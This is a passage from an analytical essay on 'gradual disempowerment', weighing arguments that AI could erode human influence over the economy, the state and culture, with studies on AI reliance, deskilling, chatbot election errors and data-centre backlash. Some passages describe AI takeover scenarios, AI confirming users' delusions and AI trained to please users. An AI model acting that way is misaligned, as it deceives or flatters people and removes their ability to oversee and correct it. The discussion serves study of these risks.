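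Duvenaud goes further than Drago and Laine: he thinks governments would come to see unemployed citizens as a source of trouble and would restrict them. If people had no wages and lived on a basic income from the state, most could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, and many would become full-time activists. With a fixed total, more money for one group would mean less for others, and officials would have to decide whose way of life deserved support. Wiblin added that if every new child were entitled to an income for life, the government would probably have to limit births.

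Duvenaud gives the Canadian truckers' protest of 2022 as an example of what governments would stop tolerating. Drivers who objected to a vaccine rule for crossing the US border parked their trucks in the capital and sounded their horns for weeks. He argues that a state can survive this when most people have jobs and other responsibilities, but not when 30% or 40% of the population is free to do it every day. In an automated economy, people would also have no trucks to protest with. He expects competition between countries to push whichever party is in power towards disempowering the public, because states that let people take a meaningful part in decisions would probably fall behind those that didn't.

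Duvenaud cites Prussia as evidence that competition can shape political systems. In an account he takes from the researcher Allan Dafoe, Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies of musketeers were beating armies of knights and poorly armed peasants, and the elite reluctantly went along with it. If military competition once forced rulers to invest in their people, a change in what wins wars could make them stop. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has argued that rulers in Prussia and elsewhere built primary schools largely to teach obedience after periods of unrest. If so, the schools are poor evidence that competition made rulers share power.

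Wiblin saw a tension in Duvenaud's forecast that people would lose political power while having more time, and better AI help, to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability to make trouble would itself provoke the crackdown. Wiblin also doubted that competition between countries would be strong enough to leave a prime minister no choice.

The cost of supporting people gives some idea of how fierce the competition would have to be. In the example economy, replacing all of the population's original wages would cost 60. That is 38% of the government's revenue but only 6% of output. A rival that paid nothing could put that 6% into factories or weapons, which might decide the outcome of a long war. In peacetime, social spending in rich democracies already varies by far more than that, from about 15% of output in South Korea to over 30% in France, and the high-spending countries have not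 disappeared. Duvenaud's argument therefore looks much stronger for a world close to war than for one at peace.

### Would votes, courts and constitutions survive?

Wiblin found it hard to believe that Britain would cancel elections soon after its people stopped working, since most of them want to live in a democracy. Rights have sometimes outlasted the needs that helped create them. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and no one lost the vote as a result. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions, partly because retirees vote in large numbers.

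But neither group lived in a country that had stopped needing people altogether. The American army still had to recruit volunteers, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. Duvenaud agreed with Wiblin that elections wouldn't disappear suddenly. He expects support for democracy to weaken slowly, along with people's ability to defend it.

Courts can restrain governments, but they often act late. In 2024, two years after the Canadian government used emergency powers to clear the truckers out of Ottawa, a federal judge ruled that it had lacked adequate grounds. Courts also rely on officials and police officers to carry out their orders, so a constitution protects people only if those who enforce it are willing to obey a judge over a president. An automated police force would do whatever its designers had built it to do when a judge and a president disagree.

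Duvenaud also thinks that people could keep the vote but achieve much less with it. Every candidate would promise to protect jobs, but none would have a workable way to slow automation, and governments rarely ask voters about matters they consider vital. He points out that no country held a referendum before building nuclear weapons. He may be too pessimistic about what voters can force on a government. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union against the advice of their prime minister and most economists, and his successors carried out the decision despite the expected harm to trade.

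Leaders have their own reasons to resist losing control. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few dozen people control the dominant countries and AI companies, and that they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, he thinks they should be able to agree to stop. He cannot see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company would end up powerless.

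One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, enjoying a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI took over and did as it pleased. Every leader who took the bargain would put pressure on the others to do the same. Davidson himself added that two countries might want a treaty enforced by their AI systems, but each would have to inspect the other's code and training data to trust its promises, and neither would want to give away its secrets. Both points depend on rivalry, so they explain how leaders could fail to stop a race, but they do less to explain why a president would lose control of her own government.

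### The dispute over the British monarchy

Kulveit answers that people can hold an office without controlling what is done in its name, as suggested by the British tax authority, which still formally serves the King. When the authority's forerunners began collecting customs duties in about the thirteenth century, the king had a lot of say in what people paid and could spend the money himself. The titles survived, but the king lost this power in what Duvenaud describes as a very gradual process, as the important discussions and decisions moved to Parliament and the free press.

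The commenter who brought up the execution of Charles I denied that kings lost their power gradually in the sense that matters. Charles had tried to rule against Parliament, and when James II tried again, his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up the rest of their powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. The commenter concluded that if AI followed the same course, it would violently seize a few countries and the others would then surrender without a fight, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to the process Kulveit has in mind.

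Money played a large part in this history, which fits Duvenaud's general point about dependence. Charles I governed for eleven years without calling a Parliament. He had little reason to consult anyone while he could pay his own way, partly from customs duties and other levies that Parliament had not approved. He recalled Parliament in 1640 only because he needed money to fight the Scots.

The dates support both sides, for different periods. Revolt and war in the seventeenth century settled whether the king or Parliament had the final say. After that, royal power did decline quietly. No monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708, and in 1760 George III handed over the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment from Parliament. Kulveit is right that an office can keep its ceremonies for centuries after losing its power. But the quiet period came after Parliament had shown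 that it could defeat a king, and Parliament's members wanted the power that kings were losing. The monarchy is therefore not an example of gradual disempowerment, which is supposed to happen without a contest or a winner.

### Where power concentration begins

A government that no longer needs its citizens could be a case of power concentration or of general disempowerment, and an ordinary citizen might not notice the difference. Under power concentration, a president might decide everything and have AI systems carry out her orders. Under general disempowerment, the president and her ministers would sign whatever the AI systems put in front of them, and couldn't change course if they tried.

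Power could become concentrated in a small group as gradually and unintentionally as it could be lost by everybody. Davidson's interview was about deliberate seizures of power, in which a small group subverts the army, builds its own forces, or wins office and removes the checks on itself. But he also accepts that power could become concentrated slowly, with no plot, if the elite let markets and competition run their course while everyone else lost influence. He calls this "gradual power concentration" and believes the political argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* supports it much better than it supports the loss of power by everybody.

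The four kinds of dependence show why he thinks so. Each soldier or official whom AI replaces is one fewer person who can refuse the president's orders, so she gains power as citizens lose it. The argument that she loses power too needs a further claim about what happens at the top, and critics such as Davidson complain that it moves from "most people" losing power to "all people" losing it without properly defending such a claim. Kulveit defends it by arguing that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than controls it, and that government AI would be loyal to the institution rather than to her. That may describe many prime ministers, but it describes dictators less well. A president who could reprogram the AI to obey her personally would also have good reason to try, though Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight such a move.

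Duvenaud doesn't think the distinction matters much to the people being governed. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin, and he would be more afraid of human rulers who had no use for him than of a machine government that needed him. Being needed offers only limited protection, since North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers and treats them terribly. The distinction does affect what citizens could do. In the first country, they could still try to persuade the president or replace her with a successor who could restore their rights, while in the second, replacing her would achieve nothing.

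Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people's ties to the state weaken for some time, until much of the military is automated, and that control is then seized quickly, either in a coup or by some unfamiliar kind of government.

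## How AI could shape culture and everyday decisions

People losing their place in the economy and the state could still resist, as long as they objected to what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could change what people object to by taking over much of the work of making and spreading culture, meaning the beliefs, habits, stories and tastes people pick up from one another. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls this the most insidious route to disempowerment because it affects the values people would need to recognise and resist the problem.

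### How ideas spread

In the essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit uses Black Forest cake to explain cultural evolution, the process by which culture changes through variation and selective copying. Cooks make the cake in slightly different ways, and other cooks copy the versions they like. One version may spread because it tastes better and another because it looks good on Instagram, without anyone planning the result. Ideologies and manners change in much the same way.

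Until recently, people did all the copying, which kept some ideas from spreading. A cake recipe won't be passed on if it is a million words long or kills whoever makes it. Kulveit thinks a similar limit applies to ideologies. His example is an 1856 prophecy by Nongqawuse, a young woman from the Xhosa people of southern Africa. She said that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The prophecy spread, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief died out because it ruined the community that held it. Ideologies that last can be terrible for outsiders, but they must leave enough believers alive to pass them on.

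AI could weaken this limit because it can make, filter and spread ideas itself. It already writes articles and songs, chooses which posts people see, and talks privately with hundreds of millions of users. Some of its language has also spread into human speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that people giving talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

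AI systems also pick up ideas from one another's output. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. AI-written voter guides for the 2026 US elections had a similar problem. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots made for addresses in every US county. Many of the errors came from websites that also appeared to have used AI.

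Kulveit compares this change to a virus that jumps between species. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, but one that lives mainly in bats can kill the people it occasionally infects and keep spreading. Likewise, a belief that spread mostly among AI systems could survive even if it ruined every person who adopted it. He thinks such beliefs are less likely to cause mass self-destruction than to persuade people to devote their resources to spreading them.

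One reader objected that this argument would also predict ideas evolving to destroy the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas can spread without any Xhosa believers. Yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another pointed out that ideas which don't depend on people have no particular tendency to harm them. Both are right that the virus comparison shows only that a safeguard would weaken, not that harmful ideas would win. But the survival of the Xhosa offers limited reassurance about AI, because the ideas around them spread among other people, who need food and shelter as they do, and AI systems don't.

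A minority of the Xhosa refused to kill their cattle, and any society can more easily correct a bad idea if some of its members never adopt it. AI might reduce this variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to help with their own work from those who let it produce the work for them. The second approach makes it easier to get started, but people who use it tend to produce similar results. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but that those stories resembled one another more. AI can also have the opposite effect. In the board game Go, human players began making more original moves after AI beat the best of them.

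### Would people's money protect them?

Davidson expects people to keep their capital, and he thinks this would also protect their culture. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that people would rather deal with AI systems that are good for them. Harmful culture would therefore lose out if people had most of the money, even if it first spread among AI systems.

Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. His example is the large crosses he sees on mountain tops when he climbs in the Alps. Biology can explain why people want food and warmth, but not why anyone would want a cross at 3,000 metres. If AI produced most culture, it would help shape what people wanted to buy, and their buying power would protect them only to the extent that those new wants served their interests.

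Suppose a widow with $5 million spends years watching AI-made films and talking to an AI companion. She comes to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors, and leaves everything to a foundation that promotes their interests. The market has given her what she wanted, and nobody has robbed or outcompeted her. Her belief is one that worries Kulveit, as is the idea that people should plug themselves into machines that keep them blissful and stop caring about the real world. If such beliefs became common, they could transfer wealth away from people in a way that competition alone doesn't explain. Voting might not prevent this, because voters could share these beliefs. Kulveit writes, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

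Kulveit argues that people with little money can shape the views of the rich, and cites a group of anonymous accounts on X as evidence. He told Davidson that the accounts are run by people in India and Pakistan who live mainly on what they earn from their posts. He said they often influence right-wing American debate on X, and also influence what Elon Musk thinks, though he is more than ten million times richer. If Kulveit is right, owning X didn't protect Musk from their influence. But Kulveit didn't show that the accounts changed Musk's mind, and they may have only told him what he already believed.

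Davidson answered that ideas bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, so selection was still working against them. This protection is slow, since a man that rich can lose a lot of influence and still have more than almost anyone. Davidson also noted that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. Another participant in the discussion asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. Human ownership means that culture serves some person's interests, but not necessarily the audience's. For example, the owner of a company that publishes AI-written posts earns money from attention, and rivals will take her audience if she holds back, even if she thinks the posts are bad for people and keeps her own children away from them.

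One commenter was more hopeful, and used Voltaire as an example. The commenter argued that the court of Louis XVI read him despite his hostile opinions because few people were as witty, and hardly any of those few defended the aristocracy. AI would make wit common. Even if groups that wanted people to stay in charge paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% might be as engaging as the rest, and people would choose it if they preferred its message.

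This reply works much better if people control their own feeds. If 1% of content were pro-human and a feed picked items at random, a pro-human item would need to be 99 times as likely as any other to hold someone's attention before such items made up half of what people watched. If people could ask for what they liked and get it, that 1% would be enough, provided it could fill their free time. The reply also assumes that people would still prefer pro-human content when they got to choose, and Kulveit worries that this preference would already have changed.

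Another of Kulveit's readers accepted that AI-made culture might lead people to waste their wealth, but didn't see it as a special crisis. He thought people would probably use most of their resources badly by their own values anyway, and that this was the larger loss.

### When advice becomes a decision

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter named Taylor who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for help with her ballot. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the second round of a mayoral election, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced.

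Taylor still made the decision, because she had chosen the aim herself and could read the guides. She would have handed it over to Claude if she had filled in whatever names it gave her without caring why. That change can be hard to notice, even for the voter, because her questions and ballot might look the same after she has stopped thinking about the answers.

*Who's in Charge?* looked for this kind of change in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who both helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly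 rated each conversation's potential to cause these problems, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that a problem had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the AI had written.

The table combines the paper's figures with the severe rates in *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research.

| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
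|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate.

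These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Most of the users involved had asked for this sort of help. Some requested word-for-word scripts for romantic messages over 50 or 100 exchanges, including how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent such messages later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

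Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who leaves feedback could explain this. If the approval is genuine, a company that trains its AI to please users in the short term could unintentionally make the problem worse.

The measurements have serious weaknesses. Claude itself rated the conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels, so a rating that confused moderate with severe would still count as within one level. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision and never told Claude. They think the true rate of harm is probably higher than the one they found.

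The paper is even further from measuring a loss of control over society. Someone who lets AI make every decision and is always happy with the results might not count as disempowered under its definition, yet the gradual scenario is about people like her. Someone who regrets sending an AI-written message, by contrast, can close the app and write the next one herself. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more deeply built into society than anything it measured.

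### Reliance and loss of skill

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" to mean that people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Several experiments have tested parts of this idea by giving AI to some people and not to others.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave volunteers reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant deliberately set up to be wrong some of the time. Volunteers with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical trust "cognitive surrender". But on these figures, using the assistant would raise a person's average score if it was right more than about 38% of the time (the break-even point, where 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). Relying on AI can therefore be sensible for each person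 even if it leaves nobody able to catch its mistakes.

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam they took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

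Adults learning a work skill had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% without one, and they were not significantly faster at the task. Developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. That difference may partly reflect who chose to ask for explanations, since developers decided for themselves how to use the AI.

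The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from an observational study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so fatigue could also explain the drop.

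None of these researchers followed people for more than a few months, so their results can't show whether the losses last. Losing a skill may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The skills most worth keeping for a society are probably those it would need to check AI's work or manage without AI, like the skills of the few trained buyers the furniture maker could have kept. A hospital that noticed its doctors getting worse could make them practise, if it still had some good enough to teach.

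### What surveys and voting tests add

A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). An 11-country survey by the Christian organisation Young Life found that a similar share of young people had AI companions, most of whom said they could open up to the AI more easily than to some friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

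Older people seem much less interested. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support or advice. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap between Pew and Gallup, since "advice" can include help with a recipe as well as help with a divorce.

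Asking AI for advice is also very different from depending on it. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people in Gallup's study had used AI at most a few times in the past month. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. A researcher could test for dependence by taking the AI away for a month and seeing whether they turned to other people or struggled to cope.

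Elections link AI more directly to political control. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. By late October the project had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products to questions about the midterm elections, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

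In a nonprofit's test, 13.9% of the answers chatbots gave in October on how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story on the test, adds that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. A separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead voters. One chatbot twice gave the wrong date for election day.

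Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Reporters and researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and most chatbots handled them well. The AI summaries that some search engines put above their results were less reliable.

These tests measure accuracy, but dependence could grow even as accuracy improves. Voters who get a wrong polling date from a chatbot may learn to check its answers, but they would have little reason to check after ten years of correct ones. A lower error rate would therefore help voters, but it would not show that they relied on AI any less.

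NPR also asked five chatbots which candidates to choose, and four of them produced lists when pressed. Influence over votes matters more here than mistakes about dates, but NPR didn't measure how many voters would follow such a list or whether the lists would change any results. The evidence that voters were losing control of elections would be much stronger if campaigns began to put more effort into influencing chatbots' answers than into persuading voters.

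## Whether the losses would feed on one another and become permanent

People who lose influence in one part of society can often use another part to win it back. Workers whose employers ignored them have voted for parties that passed labour laws, and citizens whose governments ignored them have joined movements that changed public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could turn these connections against people, so that a loss of influence in the economy, the state or culture would cause losses in the other two. They warn in the conference version of their paper that the loss could be "effectively irreversible".

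### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues say that each of the three systems influences the other two, which makes six links. Most of these links are easy to find in ordinary politics.

Money affects what governments do. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If AI-run businesses earned most of a country's income, they could pay for most of its lobbying. Governments in turn affect the economy through taxes, permits and subsidies. Virginia exempts large data centres from sales tax, which helped it attract the world's biggest cluster, although a data centre employs few people once it is running. A state that depended on such companies for revenue would have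 reason to write more rules in their favour.

Money also affects culture, because somebody has to pay for it. After advertising moved online, US newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, and many towns lost the reporters who covered council meetings. Culture affects the economy by changing what people will buy. In the 1790s, perhaps 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar grown by enslaved workers. A public that considered human staff slow and careless would not boycott a company for dismissing them.

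Changes in culture can also become law. Support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. A belief that AI ought to govern could spread in the same way. Governments affect culture mainly through schools, broadcasting and censorship. In the late nineteenth century, French schools punished children for speaking Breton and helped make French the language of nearly everyone in the country. A government that no longer needed informed citizens could use schools to make people content with having no say.

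These links worry Kulveit and colleagues partly because people often repair one system by relying more on another. If wages disappeared, the obvious remedy would be for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their income as well as their rights. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit called the state in this situation "a more load-bearing component of the system".

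### How strong the feedback would have to be

Losses can spread without growing out of control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems, and AI takes away 10 points in the economy. A fraction k of that loss passes to the state, the same fraction of the state's loss passes to culture, and the same fraction of culture's loss passes back to the economy. The total loss is 10 + 10k + 10k² + …, which equals 10/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1.

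| Fraction passed on (k) | Total loss | Lost in the economy | Lost in the state | Lost in culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| 1 | No limit | Everything | Everything | Everything |

When k is 0.5, feedback doubles the original loss and then fades. Even when k is 0.9, people keep more than 60 points in every system. Each round takes as much as the one before only when k reaches 1, and the losses then continue until nothing is left. Losses in one system plausibly cause some loss in the others, but a small loss would become total only if k were very close to 1. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate k. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that when failures spread between power, communications and transport networks, people's responses can dampen the disruption, and feedback that makes it worse may still have a limit.

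The total loss depends heavily on how much people resist. If k is 0.9 without resistance, the total loss is 100 points. If people win back half of each loss before it spreads, the effective fraction is 0.45 and the total loss is about 18 points.

There is also reason to think k would rise over time. People win back losses by using the influence they still have elsewhere, and a population with 90 points in each system can do this more easily than one with 40. A society might therefore recover well from its first few losses and badly from later ones, so its early recoveries would be poor evidence that it could keep recovering.

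### Why systems that serve people might stop

Davidson asked in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the three systems wouldn't keep each other serving people, if they reinforce one another and all broadly serve people now. He had understood the argument to be that people would first lose their economic power and then, as a result, their hold on culture and the state. Since he expects people to keep their capital, he didn't see how this would start.

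One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation. The co-author accepted that money and culture are closely linked, but saw no reason they couldn't go wrong together, and worried most that people would come to believe in handing AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that this belief could spread while people were still rich, because ordinary competition would encourage it. But he concluded that competition would then be the main cause of the problem, and that the interaction among the three systems would contribute very little.

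The co-author showed that feedback could go either way but didn't explain why it would change direction. The reason could be the loss of implicit influence. If all three systems serve people mainly because the systems need them, AI would weaken people's influence over all three at once. In the illustration, when k is 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points in each system would lead to a total loss of 60, compared with 20 if only one system had the initial loss. The argument would then depend less on feedback and more on AI actually replacing people across the economy, government and culture.

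### Dependence that people cannot undo

A permanent loss needs a separate explanation, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers one based on dependence on AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. In their account, AI starts by writing emails and doing routine administration, and later supervises departments and supply chains that no person could manage. Because AI-run businesses move so quickly, everyone else needs more AI to keep up.

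Eventually essential services cannot run without AI, and people have lost the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to that on a power grid, which nobody could switch off without enormous harm. A country that removed AI from its military would likewise be at the mercy of countries that hadn't.

The power grid is an odd comparison, because people depend on it completely and still control it. Regulators set its prices, governments decide which power stations to close, and engineers replace its parts while it is running. Dependence on AI would become a loss of control only if people could no longer change what the AI was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because they think commerce would move too fast for people to understand, but the comparison doesn't support that part of their argument.

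Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep the legal authority to switch off an AI system, and physical access to the machines, but find it harder and harder to switch the system off because there is no workable alternative. Switching off one copy may also achieve little if other organisations run their own copies, or if people and software have already acted on its decisions.

Suppose a national health service once employed 2,000 people to schedule operations and now uses AI instead. The health minister has the legal power to make the service stop using AI at any time. If it has kept 500 schedulers, and each scheduler can train one new colleague a year, it will have 2,000 again after two years. If it has kept 50, it will need more than five years. If it has kept none, nobody is left to teach the job, and the minister would be reckless to use her power even though she still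 has it.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend maintaining independent backup systems and staff skills, and rehearsing the switch back to human control. They add that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove a loss is permanent. They count a loss as permanent only if no realistic way back remains. By that standard, much of what Hendrycks and colleagues call irreversible is only very expensive to reverse, and countries sometimes pay for such reversals. Germany closed all its nuclear power stations between 2011 and 2023, although they had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. It could do so because it had other ways of generating power.

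### Whether people would fight back

In the illustration, resistance keeps k low, and Jedlička complains that the gradual scenarios mostly leave it out. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He thinks they extend current trends into the future and treat the public as onlookers.

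Jedlička can point to many cases in which people resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He imagines a similar conflict over AI, between "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on it and opponents who have lost work or independence. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than farm labourers were.

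People's beliefs about AI could matter more in such a conflict than what AI has done. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The political effect of layoffs likewise depends on whom the public blames. Economists may argue for years about whether AI reduced hiring of young workers, but voters who have already made up their minds will act before that is settled.

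Jedlička also objects to the idea of a single worldwide decline. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore expects people to lose influence at different speeds in different places, and perhaps not at all in some. That could make the losses less likely to be permanent, because a country that had kept its human skills and institutions could help others rebuild theirs. But if Duvenaud is right about competition between countries, the more cautious ones would be under pressure to become less cautious.

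People also tend to resist being steered. Psychologists call the urge to restore a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away "reactance". A teenager whose AI tutor monitors and corrects her all day might come to hate AI in general. Jedlička admits that another child might instead grow attached to it and later defend it politically. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak.

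Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's expectations of powerful AI provoke a reaction strong enough to change how companies build it or governments control it. This could happen before powerful AI exists. A widely believed warning about disempowerment might then help prevent it, in which case the warning would look wrong afterwards.

His criticism identifies a real gap, but resistance also has to succeed. The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the army moved in, and the mills kept their machines. The Swing rioters did better. According to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, threshing machines did not return on the old scale. One likely reason is that labour was so cheap that the machines saved farmers little money. Protest may therefore work best where automation offers the smallest gains, whereas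 AI's supporters expect its gains to be very large.

Many of the workers who later won better conditions did so by striking, which depended on employers needing them. The American screenwriters, one of Jedlička's modern examples, had the same leverage when they stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to fade, and they think AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also concedes that past societies' escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another.

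### Data centres as a test

Americans did push back against part of the AI industry in 2026, by limiting data centre construction. Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) describes a plan in Maine to stop projects above 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects. The legislature approved what would have been the first statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

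New York went further. Its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits on 4 June (French 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The order lasts one year (Hale 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*). Large projects, including data centres, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Some legislators still thought the order too weak, and in early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

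Most of the successful opposition was local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, though governors and state legislators hesitated to copy New York. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) had already reported in June that state bills were struggling while towns were winning. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia of 47 local measures that voters had decided by 4 November. They chose tighter control in 46. Six days after the midterm elections, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until the end of June 2027.

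These results support Jedlička over anyone who expects the public to be passive. Within months, ordinary voters used existing institutions to obstruct some of the world's richest companies. The 46 victories probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, they show that explicit influence over the AI industry works when enough people care.

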